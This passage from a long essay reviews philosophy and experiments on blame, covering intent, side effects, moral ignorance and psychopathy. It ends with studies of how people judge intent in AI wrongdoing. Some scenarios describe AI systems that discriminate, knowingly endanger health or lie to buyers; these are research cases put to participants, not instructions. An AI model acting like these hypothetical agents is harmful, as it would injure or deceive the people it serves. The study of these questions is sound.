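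Malle and colleagues doubt that outcomes matter much in themselves. They cite a meta-analysis in which the severity of an outcome correlated only weakly with blame (0.17 on average). They also suggest that a bad outcome leads people to infer a bad state of mind, such as greater carelessness. Kupfer (2026), in *Mental states*, calls this "backwards inference". Cushman's scenarios make this inference less likely because they specify what Jenny believed and wanted, so outcomes probably do have some influence of their own.

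The scenarios show a large effect of factual belief, but none of them varied whether Jenny knew that burning people is wrong, so they do not test the effect of moral knowledge. The scenarios also involve injuries such as burns and broken ankles, and Young and Saxe (2011) caution that intent may not matter in the same way for all moral judgments.

### Did the chairman harm the environment intentionally?

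*Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (Knobe, 2003) reports the best-known experiment on foreseen side effects. Some participants read a story in which the vice-president of a company proposes a new programme to the chairman, saying it will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and it harms the environment. Other participants read the same story, except that the programme helps the environment, and the chairman doesn't care about that either.

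Knobe reports that 82% of those who read about the harm said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read about the help said he helped it intentionally. Philosophers call this difference the side-effect effect, or the Knobe effect.

The result is troubling because the chairman's state of mind seems to be the same in both stories. He expects the side effect and is indifferent to it. If people call only the harm intentional, the word partly expresses their disapproval. That doesn't fit the five-part concept well, since the chairman has no desire to harm the environment. It is a bigger problem for the path model, in which people decide whether an act was intentional before deciding how much to blame someone. If disapproval influences the first decision, the reasoning is partly circular. This influence also makes it hard to interpret witnesses who say that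 the shop assistant burned the buyer intentionally.

Feltz's *The Knobe Effect* sorts explanations of the effect by whether they appeal to the concept of intentional action itself. Knobe's explanation does, because he thinks moral considerations are part of how people apply the concept, not a bias that distorts it. His *Person as scientist, person as moralist* extends the argument to judgments about what caused what.

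Malle and colleagues attribute much of the effect to the limited answers the question allows. People who can only say whether the harm was intentional can't say that the chairman knew about it and should have stopped it. When a study asked participants to choose the most accurate of several descriptions, 86% said that the chairman harmed the environment "knowingly" and 1% said "intentionally". This is a good reason not to take the 82% at face value, but it doesn't quite show that people consider the harm unintentional, because someone can think both words apply and choose the more accurate one.

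Knobe and Burra (2006), in *The Folk Concepts of Intention and Intentional Action*, suggest that people's use of "intention" depends on what they believe about someone's state of mind, while their use of "intentionally" also depends on whether they think the behaviour was good or bad. Asking whether it was the assistant's intention to burn the buyer should therefore reveal more about what people think he was aiming at than asking whether he burned the buyer intentionally.

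Knobe also found that people blamed the chairman heavily for the harm but gave him little praise for the help. *Moral Bookkeeping* (Douven, Hindriks and Wenmackers, 2023) proposes that people judge the outcome and the chairman's indifference separately and add the two verdicts together. The study tested this on 251 participants with the chairman's story and two similar ones, about a mayor who builds a bridge and a president who builds a dam. Participants rated each leader from −10 (most blame) to 10 (most praise). Some versions left out the indifference and any warning about the side effect, while others included the indifference but left the side effect unknown.

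| | Outcome alone | Indifference alone | Sum of the two | Full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | −1.58 | −3.25 | −4.83 | −3.34 |
| Help | 5.34 | −3.25 | 2.09 | 1.58 |

The sums did not differ significantly from the ratings of the full stories, and adding each participant's two separate verdicts predicted the overall verdict better than either verdict did alone. Simple addition explains the harm ratings less well, because indifference alone drew almost as much blame as indifference and damage together. The proposal is about praise and blame, and leaves open why people call the harm intentional. Still, people blamed someone for not caring even when they didn't know whether he had caused any harm, so a lack of moral motivation can evidently attract blame apart from what someone intended or knew.

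### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

American criminal law often distinguishes four states of mind rather than just "intentional" and "unintentional". If the assistant calls the heater safe because he wants it to burn the buyer, he acts with purpose. If he doesn't want that but is practically certain it will happen, he acts with knowledge. He is reckless if he is aware of a substantial risk and ignores it, and negligent if he is unaware of a risk he should have noticed.

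Shen and colleagues (2011), in *Sorting Guilty Minds*, tested whether lay people can tell these states of mind apart. Participants reliably distinguished purposeful, negligent and blameless conduct, but they could not reliably tell knowing from reckless conduct. This is understandable, because the knowing assistant and the reckless one both go ahead although they realise that the buyer may get hurt, and they differ only in how sure they are. So many of the people who said that the chairman acted "knowingly" may not have been thinking about whether he was certain of the damage or merely aware of a risk.

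Malle and Nelson (2003) argue that people use the everyday concept of intentionality consistently, and that it could clarify the "bewildering variety" of related concepts in law. The everyday concept seems more likely to help separate intended from unintended harm than knowledge from recklessness, where ordinary judgments are inconsistent.

### Not knowing the facts

Most philosophers accept that ignorance of the facts can excuse a person from blame. If Anne spoons cyanide into Bill's coffee believing it is sugar, and her ignorance is not her own fault, it seems wrong to blame her for poisoning him. Kissinger-Knox, Aragon and Mizrahi, in *Does Non-Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, tested whether other people share this intuition. In their scenario, a person with a broken leg boards a train with no free seats, and Alex stays seated, either awake or asleep. Some versions replaced Alex with "you".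 Each of the 1,070 participants read one version and rated their agreement with one of three statements: that Alex ought to give up the seat, deserves blame for not doing so, or deserves forgiveness.

People generally agreed that Alex ought to give up the seat, even when Alex was asleep. But the most common responses supported blaming Alex when awake and opposed it when asleep, and the reverse was true for forgiveness. The sleeping Alex presumably understands right and wrong, including that people on crutches should get a seat, but doesn't know that someone on crutches is standing there.

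But a sleeping passenger can't give up a seat, so participants may have been excusing Alex's inability rather than Alex's ignorance. Kissinger-Knox and colleagues reply that Alex can't move only because Alex is asleep and therefore unaware. This doesn't separate the two explanations, since sleep removes both control and knowledge. Cushman's experiment is better evidence because Jenny is awake and could stop welding at any time, yet people still judge her much less harshly if she thinks the metal won't burn anyone.

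Ignorance excuses less if someone should have known better. In studies that Malle and colleagues discuss, a homeowner hears noises, finds a man going through his daughter's dresser, and shoots him dead. People blamed the homeowner more if the man was the daughter's boyfriend, who had come to pick up some clothes for her, than if he was a burglar with a long criminal record, even though the homeowner took him for an intruder in both stories. Almost all of the difference in blame was associated with how negligent people judged the homeowner to be. Malle and colleagues argue that when a belief turns out to be false, people start to wonder whether the person had good grounds for it.

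The mistaken shop assistant would face the same doubt. If he had watched the heater run for an hour before calling it safe, people would probably accept that he made an honest mistake. If he had called it safe without looking, he still wouldn't have known about the fault or lied, but his excuse would be much weaker.

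## Does not knowing right from wrong lessen blame?

Philosophers usually hold someone responsible for an act only if the person had enough control over it and enough knowledge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). The shop assistant who honestly believed the heater was safe lacked knowledge of a fact. The trader who grew up thinking that lying to customers is just part of business knows the facts but lacks moral knowledge. Philosophers disagree about whether this ignorance should lessen his blame, and ordinary people are less lenient than some of those philosophers assumed.

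### A dictator's son

The best-known case is JoJo, from Wolf's *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility* (1987). JoJo is the favourite son of Jo the First, the sadistic dictator of a small country. He grows up at his father's side and comes to share his father's values. As an adult, he sends people to prison, torture or death on a whim. Nobody forces him to, and when he asks himself whether he really wants to be this sort of person, he answers yes.

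JoJo fully intends what he does. Wolf used his case to criticise theories on which people are responsible for whatever comes from their "deep self", roughly the values and desires they stand behind on reflection. Such theories explain why a kleptomaniac seems less responsible than an ordinary thief, since she steals on an urge she disowns. JoJo doesn't disown any of his desires, so he is responsible according to these theories. Wolf thought this conclusion "dubious at best", because it is unclear whether anyone with his childhood could have turned out differently.

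Wolf therefore added that a responsible person must be sane, a condition she adapted from the legal test for insanity and which requires being able to know right from wrong. People aren't excused just because they didn't entirely choose their values, since nobody does. JoJo fails Wolf's condition because his upbringing left him unable to see that his values are mistaken. Wolf says much the same of Nazis, slaveholders and male chauvinists, who on this view were not fully responsible either.

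Faraci and Shoemaker (2010), in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, object that Wolf infers too quickly that JoJo, who doesn't know torture is wrong, couldn't have found out. If he couldn't have, it is hard to see how anyone could blame him. If he could have, we still need to ask whether his ignorance is his own fault.

### The argument that moral ignorance excuses

Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, argues that moral ignorance can excuse even someone who could have known better. He starts with a factual mistake. While out walking, Ed watches for signs but misses them and strays onto private land. Ed could have looked up the boundaries at the municipal office, but nobody expects walkers to do that, so he isn't to blame.

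Rosen then turns to a Sumerian lord who buys and sells slaves. People in the lord's world think it is terrible to be a slave, as it is terrible to be ill, but no one has ever suggested that keeping slaves is wrong. Rosen thinks it would have taken a "moral genius" to see it. The argument can be set out in steps:

1. Someone who does wrong because they don't know a fact is to blame only if they are to blame for not knowing it.
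2. The same goes for someone who doesn't know that the act is wrong.
3. People are to blame for their ignorance only if they neglected something they should have done to avoid it, such as asking questions or stopping to think.
4. Some people who don't know that their act is wrong, such as the Sumerian lord, neglected nothing of the kind.
5. These people are therefore not to blame for the act, however wrong it is.

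Rosen (2003), in *Culpability and Ignorance*, defends the second step, and Michael Zimmerman also treats moral and factual ignorance alike.

A more familiar case is Smith, an American father in 1952 who saves for his sons' college education but not for his daughters'. When his daughters reproach him years later, he ought to apologise, and Rosen agrees that it would be unseemly to make excuses. But Rosen thinks Smith has an excuse, because he would have had to work out for himself what took activists and thinkers decades. He isn't blameworthy just because he could in principle have known better. Fermat's Last Theorem was always provable in principle, and nobody blames Gauss or Euler for not proving it.

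Harman (2011), in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, sets out a later version of Rosen's argument that goes much further. Suppose a surgeon forgets to check a patient's chart and orders the wrong blood. Failing to check was also wrong, but she wasn't thinking about the chart, so she did that in ignorance too. We must then look for an earlier failing, such as not asking a colleague to remind her, and ask whether she knew then that she was neglecting her duty. The search ends only if we find something she did while fully believing that she should do otherwise. Rosen doubts that we can ever be sure of finding such an act, and concludes that we never know that anyone is to blame for anything.

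### Is knowing the facts enough for blame?

Several objections narrow the excuse. Harman adapts one from Alexander Guerrero: if Alice thinks a white powder is as likely to be cyanide as sugar and spoons it into Bob's coffee anyway, she is plainly to blame, even though she doesn't know it is cyanide. So ignorance alone doesn't excuse, although a sincere false belief might. Michele Moody-Adams points out that people who profit from a practice often don't want to see what is wrong with it. William FitzPatrick describes a ruthless businessman, Mr Potter, who may be to blame for arrogantly dismissing others' views on business ethics even if he never realised he was being arrogant.

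Harman thinks many wrongdoers would escape blame even after these corrections, because people can think carefully and honestly and still reach terrible moral views. One of her examples is a businessman who discusses his ruthless methods at length with a critical brother and remains convinced that these methods benefit the economy. Another is a man from a Mafia family who believes he owes nothing to outsiders and kills a shop owner for refusing to pay protection money. She finds it deeply implausible that such people are blameless.

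Harman therefore rejects the second step. Anne, who poisoned Bill's coffee thinking the poison was sugar, knew nothing that could make her blameworthy. The slaveholder knows that he is enslaving someone, and Harman thinks this is enough to make him blameworthy, even if he doesn't know that slavery is wrong. In her view, people ought to believe the moral truths that bear on what they do. Failing to believe them can be a way of caring too little about what matters, even after careful reasoning. She accepts that some people are unlucky to have become bad in this way.

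Harman is right that Anne's case doesn't support the second step. Anne knows neither what she is doing nor that it is wrong, so we can't tell from her innocence which kind of ignorance excuses her. But Harman offers little argument for her own view beyond the verdicts it gives. The best support left for Rosen is that it seems unfair to blame someone for missing what almost nobody in their position could have seen.

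In *On Being "Blameless Among One's Contemporaries"*, Arpaly accepts that moral ignorance can be honest. For a long time most people in many places, including Kant, believed that masturbation was wrong, and many of them had learned this and never heard anyone question it. Arpaly still denies that honest moral ignorance excuses wrongdoing. She uses the example of Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery although he believes that this is stealing and that he will go to hell for it. On Arpaly's reading, Huck deserves praise because he is responding to Jim's humanity, which is what makes helping him right, even though Huck doesn't know that he is doing the right thing. If someone can deserve praise for responding to the right reasons without knowing that the act is right, it is natural to think that someone can deserve blame for ignoring those reasons without knowing that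 the act is wrong.

Arpaly also warns that much apparent moral ignorance is really ignorance of facts. For example, a mother might keep her daughter from studying because a respected doctor said it would make the girl infertile. She is wrong about medicine, and if her mistake is honest, it excuses her. But a man who insists that women don't mind catcalls because no study shows they do isn't excused, since he would have noticed that women mind if he had cared about them.

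### What people say about JoJo

Wolf assumed that readers would agree with her about JoJo. When Faraci and Shoemaker taught the case, their students needed a good deal of coaching before they would excuse him, so the two tested people's reactions. They divided 90 students at Bowling Green State University into three groups of 30 and gave each group a different version of the story. The students rated how blameworthy JoJo was for sending people to prison, death or torture, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely).

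| Version | What the students read | Mean blame |
|---|---|---|
| No background | JoJo is a sadistic dictator whose way of life reflects his deepest values. | 5.8 |
| Isolated upbringing | He also grew up in a country cut off from the outside world, with his dictator father as his role model. | 4.77 |
| Isolated upbringing, then a year abroad | At 21 he also spent a year in a developed country, where he learned that other leaders treat their people with respect. | 4.93 |

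The isolated upbringing reduced blame by about one point, but no student thought JoJo entirely blameless. The year abroad made no significant difference, though Faraci and Shoemaker had expected it to raise blame again because JoJo had now come across a better way to rule. They suggest that students may have doubted whether a year abroad could undo such an upbringing, but admit that their samples may have been too small to show a difference.

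### Huck's praise

*Huck vs. JoJo* (Faraci and Shoemaker, 2014) also reports a larger experiment, which compared blame with praise. In it, Tom is a white man and a proud racist who believes he has a moral obligation to humiliate people who aren't white. In some versions he grew up in New Orleans, where he learned to respect everyone equally, and became racist as an adult. In others he grew up on an isolated island in the Louisiana bayous, where he learned to be racist. At 25 he moves to another town and sees a Black man who has fallen. He either acts on his beliefs and spits on the man, or goes against them and helps him up, much as Huck helps Jim. Each participant read one version and rated Tom's blame or praise from 1 to 7.

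| What Tom does | Learned equal respect as a child | Learned racism as a child |
|---|---|---|
| Spits on the man (mean blame) | 6.68 (84 people) | 5.40 (84 people) |
| Helps the man up (mean praise) | 4.28 (85 people) | 5.40 (83 people) |

The racist upbringing lowered blame by 1.28 points but raised praise by 1.12. If it simply made Tom less responsible for what he did, praise should have fallen too. In a follow-up with 307 people, reported in Faraci and Shoemaker's *Good Selves, True Selves*, blame again fell, from 6.6 to 5.5, while praise rose only from 4.3 to 4.9. These results suggest that a bad moral education doesn't reduce praise, but they are weaker evidence that it reliably increases it.

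Faraci and Shoemaker's explanation for the pattern was that someone with Tom's island upbringing finds it harder to see what is right, so people blame him less for missing it and are more impressed when he acts rightly. Faraci and Shoemaker compared him to someone who has been told since childhood that the duck-rabbit drawing shows a duck. People aren't surprised if that person struggles to see the rabbit, and they admire him if he spots it quickly.

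The follow-up supported a different explanation. Faraci and Shoemaker also asked whether Tom's act expressed "the person he really is deep down inside". People thought the spitting expressed Tom's true self less if he had learned racism as a child, and these answers statistically accounted for part of the difference in praise and blame. Faraci and Shoemaker suggest that people give a wrongdoer the benefit of the doubt when something outside him, such as his upbringing, readily explains what he did. Some psychologists think that people generally assume others are good deep down, which would explain the leniency towards the Tom from the island but not why people were so hard on the Tom from New Orleans.

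Daigle and Demaree-Cotton (2021), in *Blame Mitigation*, tested Wolf's explanation by asking people whether Tom was able to recognise that his act was wrong. Their 413 participants read that Tom spat on the man and that "deep down" he truly was a racist. Blame averaged 6.68 when he had a good upbringing and 6.05 when he had a bad one. Participants thought that the badly brought-up Tom was less able to recognise the wrong (4.19 against 5.13 out of 7). They also thought that his act expressed his true self less (5.64 against 6.36), although the story said plainly that it did. Both judgments helped to explain the drop in blame, but the judgment about his true self explained more of it. Wolf therefore seems to have been partly right about why people are lenient, but to have greatly overestimated how lenient they are.

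When Daigle and Demaree-Cotton asked other participants to justify their judgments in their own words, 42% mentioned capacities such as knowing right from wrong, and 9% mentioned character. People may therefore appeal to moral ignorance more often than it affects their judgments.

These studies do not isolate the effect of moral ignorance. In Faraci and Shoemaker's experiment, both Toms believe that they ought to humiliate the man, so both are morally ignorant when they spit, but one of them had once learned better. No version has Tom spit while knowing that it is wrong, so the 1.28 points measure the effect of a bad upbringing rather than of moral ignorance. The Tom from New Orleans sincerely thinks that he is doing his duty, and people still gave him almost the maximum blame. Evidently, people excuse a sincere moral mistake very little if they think that the person should have known better.

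People may therefore still blame someone they consider morally ignorant, so heavy blame of a person or an AI agent doesn't prove that people think the target understands right and wrong. But torture and spitting on a stranger are such obvious wrongs that participants may have doubted whether anyone could sincerely approve of them. The trader's lies to his customers are more ordinary, so his ignorance might excuse him more.

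### Three kinds of responsibility

Part of the disagreement about JoJo may come from different ideas of what holding him responsible involves. Gary Watson's "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996) separates two of them, which Faraci and Shoemaker summarise. One is judging what an act reveals about a person's faults and aims. The other is holding the person to a demand for goodwill, and resenting them if they don't meet it. Shoemaker later divided responsibility into three kinds:

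- attributability: the act expresses the person's character, so it can be a reason to admire or despise them;
- answerability: the act reflects the person's judgment about reasons, so it makes sense to ask why they did it and to criticise the answer;
- accountability: the person is a fit target of blame and sanction for failing to give others proper regard.

JoJo's cruelty is clearly attributable to him because it expresses values he embraces. He is also at least partly answerable for it. He can explain that he had a peasant beaten to teach the man a lesson, and we can tell him that this was a bad reason, even if he can't follow all of our criticism. Intent alone doesn't guarantee even this much responsibility. The kleptomaniac takes the chocolate bar on purpose, but the theft may reflect little of what she values.

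Accountability is harder to settle. One argument against holding JoJo accountable is that blame is a way of communicating a demand. When we resent someone, we demand that they recognise what they did and make amends, which seems pointless if they can't understand us. JoJo would probably be puzzled. On this view, we could despise him and lock him up to protect others, but resenting him would be a mistake.

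Talbert (2021) replies that the actions of people without moral competence can still matter to others in a way that makes blame appropriate. Even if a psychopath is incapable of "cruelty" in the full sense, his victim may have good reason to resent how he treated her. Talbert also argues that one case for the view that blame requires the capacity for moral understanding would really show that blame requires actual understanding. That requirement would excuse someone who could easily have understood but never bothered to, which few people would accept.

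*Indifference as excuse* (2023) argues nearly the opposite, that the more a wrongdoer acts from indifference, the less blameworthy he is "in a properly interpersonal way". Whether JoJo is a good target for blame depends largely on what blame is for. He is a poor target if blame must get through to him now, but a good one if it can simply register that he treated people as though they didn't matter. A middle position is also possible, since Faraci and Shoemaker note that we sometimes blame people hoping they will come to see reasons they couldn't see before.

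### Psychopathy

Psychopathy, a disorder marked by callousness and a lack of empathy, is the standard real-life test of these ideas. In *The Selves and the Shoemaker*, Finlay (2011) attributes to Shoemaker the argument that psychopaths aren't criminally responsible because their emotional deficiency makes them insensitive to moral reasons. Finlay objects that the argument's key terms are ambiguous, and that once they are made precise, the argument either changes their meaning partway through or conflicts with the evidence. For example, "insensitive to moral reasons" could mean that psychopaths don't recognise the reasons, or that they recognise them and don't care.

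Much of the evidence comes from asking people to distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Hitting a classmate would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, whereas talking in class is wrong only because a rule forbids it. In the 1990s James Blair found that psychopathic offenders failed to make this distinction, treating breaches of convention as moral wrongs. Many took this as a sign that psychopathic offenders don't really know what is morally wrong, but the offenders may just have been trying to make a good impression.

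In 2012 Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl gave 109 prisoners a version of the test in which condemning everything would not help. They told the prisoners that half of the listed acts were moral wrongs and asked them to pick which ones. Overall psychopathy scores didn't predict how well the prisoners did, but IQ and some specific psychopathic traits did. The researchers concluded that there isn't enough evidence to say psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong.

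The result casts doubt on a simple claim of moral ignorance, but it doesn't establish moral understanding. A prisoner could learn which acts society condemns and sort them correctly without grasping why they are wrong. He could also grasp the reasons and not care. Rosen imagines such a person, Bonnie, who shoves aside a parent with two small children and takes their cab in the rain. She knows she has no right to it, but the family's feelings don't matter much to her. Rosen counts her indifference as a form of ignorance, because she doesn't know how much other people matter. If she isn't to blame for that ignorance, and in his story a virus caused it, then she has an excuse for taking the cab. He admits the argument is contentious, and it erases the difference between not knowing and not caring. It seems better to say that Bonnie has moral knowledge but lacks moral motivation.

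Ordinary people don't readily excuse psychopaths. In another experiment by Daigle and Demaree-Cotton, 302 participants read about a man who kicks and spits on someone who has fallen. Depending on the version, he does this because of a football rivalry, psychopathic callousness or a paranoid delusion. The table gives average ratings out of 7.

| | Football rivalry | Psychopathy | Delusion |
|---|---|---|---|
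| Blame | 6.75 | 6.06 | 4.33 |
| Act expresses his true self | 5.87 | 5.61 | 3.60 |
| Able to recognise the wrong | 5.02 | 3.86 | 2.59 |
| Able to motivate himself to do right | 4.06 | 3.21 | 2.73 |

People thought the psychopathic man was less able than the football fan to recognise that he was doing wrong, but they blamed him almost as much. They blamed the man with the delusion far less. He may also have been wrong about the facts, such as whether the other man was a threat, so the lower blame isn't clear evidence that moral ignorance excuses wrongdoing. Blame didn't detectably depend on whether people thought the man could motivate himself to do right.

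### Young children

A small child may pull her mother's hair on purpose, but few people would blame her for it. Daigle and Demaree-Cotton mention two possible explanations: she may not understand that it hurts, or she may be too immature to have a settled character that the act could express.

Research on moral and conventional rules complicates the first explanation for older children. Studies by Judith Smetana and others suggest that by the age of three or four, many children already see hitting as wrong in a way that breaking a nursery rule isn't. People still hold a four-year-old much less accountable than an adult who does the same thing. So the ability to tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention can't be enough for full accountability, and a prisoner who passes the test may still lack something else it requires.

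## Do people think an AI means to do harm?

If a shop assistant lies to sell a heater, most people assume he meant to deceive the buyer. They are less consistent in judging whether an AI means to do harm. In some experiments participants attributed an AI's misdeeds to its programming, while in others they thought a robot had as much knowledge and desire as a human employee. The difference depends partly on how researchers described the AI and on whether it chose its own way of reaching a goal.

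### Real AI failures

Shank and DeSanti (2018), in *Attributions of Morality and Mind to Artificial Intelligence after Real-World Moral Violations*, asked people about seven events reported in the media. In one, an AI judging a beauty contest picked mostly light-skinned winners. Some participants read about the failure, and others read a version in which nothing went wrong. The researchers also varied whether they explained how the AI's algorithm worked.

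Only 43.5% of people who read about a failure were sure that a moral violation had occurred. Compared with people who read the harmless version, those who read about a failure thought the AI had acted more wrongly, but they did not judge the organisation, the programmer or the users more harshly. They also gave the AI moderate ratings for awareness and intentionality. People who saw more of a mind in the AI saw more intention in what it did. Explaining the algorithm to people slightly increased how much of a mind they saw in the AI.

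A rating of "moderate" intentionality is hard to interpret without a human for comparison. Wilson, Stefanik and Shank (2022) made that comparison in *How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence Versus Humans*. They took wrongs by AIs that people had reported encountering in real life and wrote nearly identical stories with human wrongdoers. Participants rated the humans' behaviour as more wrong, more intentional and more blameworthy than the AIs'. A second study found the same, and also seeing the matching story about the other kind of wrongdoer made no significant difference to participants' ratings.

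In their explanations, participants often said that the AI was programmed and so had not produced the outcome intentionally. They described the humans as highly intentional, and either held them fully responsible or excused them because they had made a mistake.

"It was only programmed" is reasonable for software that applies a fixed rule, but less convincing for an AI agent that works out its own steps, because its developers may never have considered the step that caused the harm. Upbringing also shapes what people do, but we don't usually conclude that they never act on purpose.

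Maninger and Shank (2022), in *Perceptions of Violations by Artificial and Human Actors across Moral Foundations*, compared how participants judged people and machines in 18 short scenarios covering harm, unfairness, betrayal, subversion of authority, degradation and oppression. In one, a weight-loss kiosk tells a woman how fat she looks in her jeans. Participants were more likely to think the actor had done nothing wrong when it was a machine, and they blamed machines less than they blamed people.

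The human and robot versions of the scenarios did not always match, however. In one, a human referee was "intentionally making bad calls" to help a favourite team, but the robot version left out "intentionally". One word in one of 18 scenarios can't explain the overall result, but it shows how easily this kind of comparison can introduce the difference it is meant to measure.

### Does a robot know, or only "know"?

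People also use mental words for machines without meaning them literally. A driver may say that a self-driving car "wants" to change lanes when its indicator comes on. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this the intentional stance, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. If people talk about guilty machines in the same way, their survey answers may not show that they think a machine really intended anything.

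Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, tested this with 513 participants in the United States. In their story, Jarvis manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertilizer that increases the yield but pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is a human employee, a subcontracting company or a robot with artificial intelligence "which can make its own decisions", and either knows about the pollution or doesn't. The season is either dry, so that many people fall seriously ill, or so wet that the rain dilutes the fertilizer and nobody suffers. Each participant read one of the twelve versions and rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the act was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and whether Jarvis knew about and wanted the pollution.

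Ratings of Jarvis's knowledge and desire did not differ significantly overall between the human, the company and the robot. People agreed that all three knew about the pollution when the story said so. They were more inclined to think that Jarvis wanted the pollution if Jarvis knew about it, but even then the average desire rating was below the midpoint for all three. So most people probably didn't think that either the robot or the human wanted to pollute the water.

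That makes sense, because the pollution is a side effect, like the damage done by Knobe's chairman. The experiment was therefore more a test of whether people think a robot foresees harm than of whether they think it aims at harm. In an early draft, Stuart and Kneer list a further question, whether Jarvis "intentionally polluted the groundwater", but they report no answers. Those answers would have shown whether people extend the looser, everyday sense of "intentionally" to robots.

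Stuart and Kneer then tested whether people meant "knew" literally by showing each participant four statements on one screen: Jarvis knew about the pollution, "knew" about it (in quotation marks), had information about it, or was aware of it. Someone who thinks a robot knows things only in a manner of speaking should prefer the quotation marks or the phrase about information. The pattern of ratings was much the same for all three kinds of agent, although Stuart and Kneer had expected people to prefer such wording for the robot. They conclude that people really do attribute knowledge to AI systems.

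The experiment shows that people accept the word "knew" for a robot as readily as for a person, but it is much weaker evidence of what they take the word to mean. Participants could agree with all four statements, so they never had to choose between them. Their ratings of "knew" with and without quotation marks were almost identical (a correlation of 0.97), and the marks made little difference even for the human employee. If people had understood the marks to mean "not really", they should have rejected that statement for a human who plainly did know. Many may have taken the marks for emphasis or ignored them. Participants had also just read that Jarvis "knows this", so agreeing that the robot knew may show only that they had followed the story.

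Other research that Stuart and Kneer review is also mixed. In one experiment, Kneer found that people were as willing to attribute lies and deceptive intentions to a robot as to a human, and about as willing to blame it for lying, which is close to the heater case. But Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle found that people mention needs and wants less often when explaining a robot's actions than when explaining a human's. People may find it easier to say that a machine knows something than that it wants something.

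### Less blame when the harm happens

Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution had a large effect on blame for all three agents. Unexpectedly, participants blamed the robot less when the fertilizer made people ill than when the rain prevented any harm. Stuart and Kneer call this the inverse outcome effect. In the versions where Jarvis knew and people fell ill, participants also thought the robot had known less than the human had.

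Stuart and Kneer suggest that when people suffer real harm, we want to find a human who can answer for it. Playing down the robot's guilt keeps that search open and helps avoid a responsibility gap, where a machine does harm and no person seems to deserve the blame. When nothing bad has happened, people can blame the robot freely. In their draft, they also offer two other explanations. People may use blame to teach, and think correcting the human is more useful once harm has occurred. Or they may want to make an example of someone, which works on other humans but not on other robots.

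All three are plausible, but the effect may not be real. Only 181 participants read about the robot, or about 45 for each version. The difference in blame was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant when it didn't (p = 0.078). The difference also did not appear in the next experiment by the same researchers, which used nearly the same story.

### How capable does the robot have to be?

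In that experiment, Kneer and Stuart, in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, varied what the robot could do. All 347 participants read that Jarvis the robot was aware of a 20% chance that the fertilizer would pollute the groundwater and used it anyway. There were three versions of Jarvis:

- The simplest has concepts such as "potato", "dollar" and "yield", but not "pollution" or "human health".
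- The intermediate one has those two concepts as well, can hold a conversation, and forms and tests hypotheses about what people are thinking.
- The most advanced can do all this and also has something like emotions. It learns "distress", for example, by associating the word with a low battery.

People were much less likely to say the simplest robot knew it was putting people's health at risk, and they blamed it less. Answers about the intermediate and advanced robots did not differ significantly on either question, so giving a robot emotions had no detectable effect. This is a further reason to doubt that people need to see feelings in a machine before they blame it. Participants thought using the fertilizer was about equally wrong for all three robots, so they evidently believed a robot could do something wrong without deserving much blame.

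Kneer and Stuart conclude that people begin to see a robot as reckless once it can represent what others think and feel. But the intermediate robot also gained the concepts of pollution and human health at the same time, and these alone could explain the result. A robot without the concept of human health can't know that it is endangering anyone's health, even if it can represent what others think and feel. On that interpretation, people were judging the robot by its factual knowledge, much as they would judge a human who didn't know what was in the fertilizer.

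Participants also judged the farming company less harshly for using the more capable robots. They rated its decision as less wrong and its knowledge of the risk as lower, but the difference in blame was not quite significant (p = 0.055). This is weak evidence that a machine's capability reduces the blame placed on its owner. Joo's experiment with "Tony" found a somewhat similar, small shift away from the company.

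### Intentions for humans, outcomes for machines?

The most widely quoted claim in this area comes from the physicist César Hidalgo: "People judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes." *How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021) bases this claim on dozens of scenarios and 5,904 participants in the United States. Each scenario had a human and a machine version, and participants saw one or the other. In Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, Hidalgo gives the example of a tsunami alert system that fails to warn a coastal town. *How Humans Judge Machines* also models how wrong people thought an act was, using their ratings of its harm and of the intention behind it. Wrongness depended mostly on harm for machines, but on the combination of harm and intention for humans.

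This principle is about how much weight people give to an intention they see. A second, less well-known principle in the book is about how much intention they see. People tended to think that a human had meant an act either fully or hardly at all, whereas their ratings for machines clustered in between. So they excused humans more than machines for accidents, but excused machines more for acts that looked deliberate. Wilson and colleagues' participants similarly divided the humans into those who were fully responsible and those who were merely mistaken.

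Robots and humans can get similar average ratings for desire even if people think differently about a robot's desires and a human's. Suppose half of the participants say that a human fully meant the harm and half say that he didn't mean it at all. Their average rating could be the same as for a machine that everyone rates in the middle.

The first principle is probably too strong. Scientific American reports that Hidalgo described intent as "irrelevant" to how people judge machines, but his later study with Zhang and Conway does not support that. By Zhang and colleagues' equations, when an act does the greatest possible harm, going from no perceived intention to the most possible adds 0.60 to its wrongness for a human, 0.53 for a high-agency machine and 0.22 for a low-agency machine, on a scale from 0 to 1. Intention therefore matters less for a low-agency machine than for a person, but nearly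 as much for a high-agency one. An AI agent that plans its own steps is more like the high-agency machine.

Stuart and Kneer's results also conflict with the principle. Jarvis's knowledge of the pollution affected judgments of wrongness about equally whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot. The results probably differ because Stuart and Kneer's story stated what the robot knew, while Hidalgo's model relied on how much intention participants perceived. People may have little confidence in their own guesses about what a machine intends.

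In Maninger and Shank's scenarios, blame depended more on ability and intention for machines than for humans, except when the wrong was a harm. Hidalgo and colleagues likewise found that people judged machines more severely than humans mainly when someone was physically hurt, and that differences in perceived intention did not explain this. People judged humans more severely in scenarios about unfairness, mostly because they saw more intention in what the humans did. People may therefore focus on outcomes when a machine injures someone, and on its intentions when it cheats or discriminates.

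### An AI that hacks a bank

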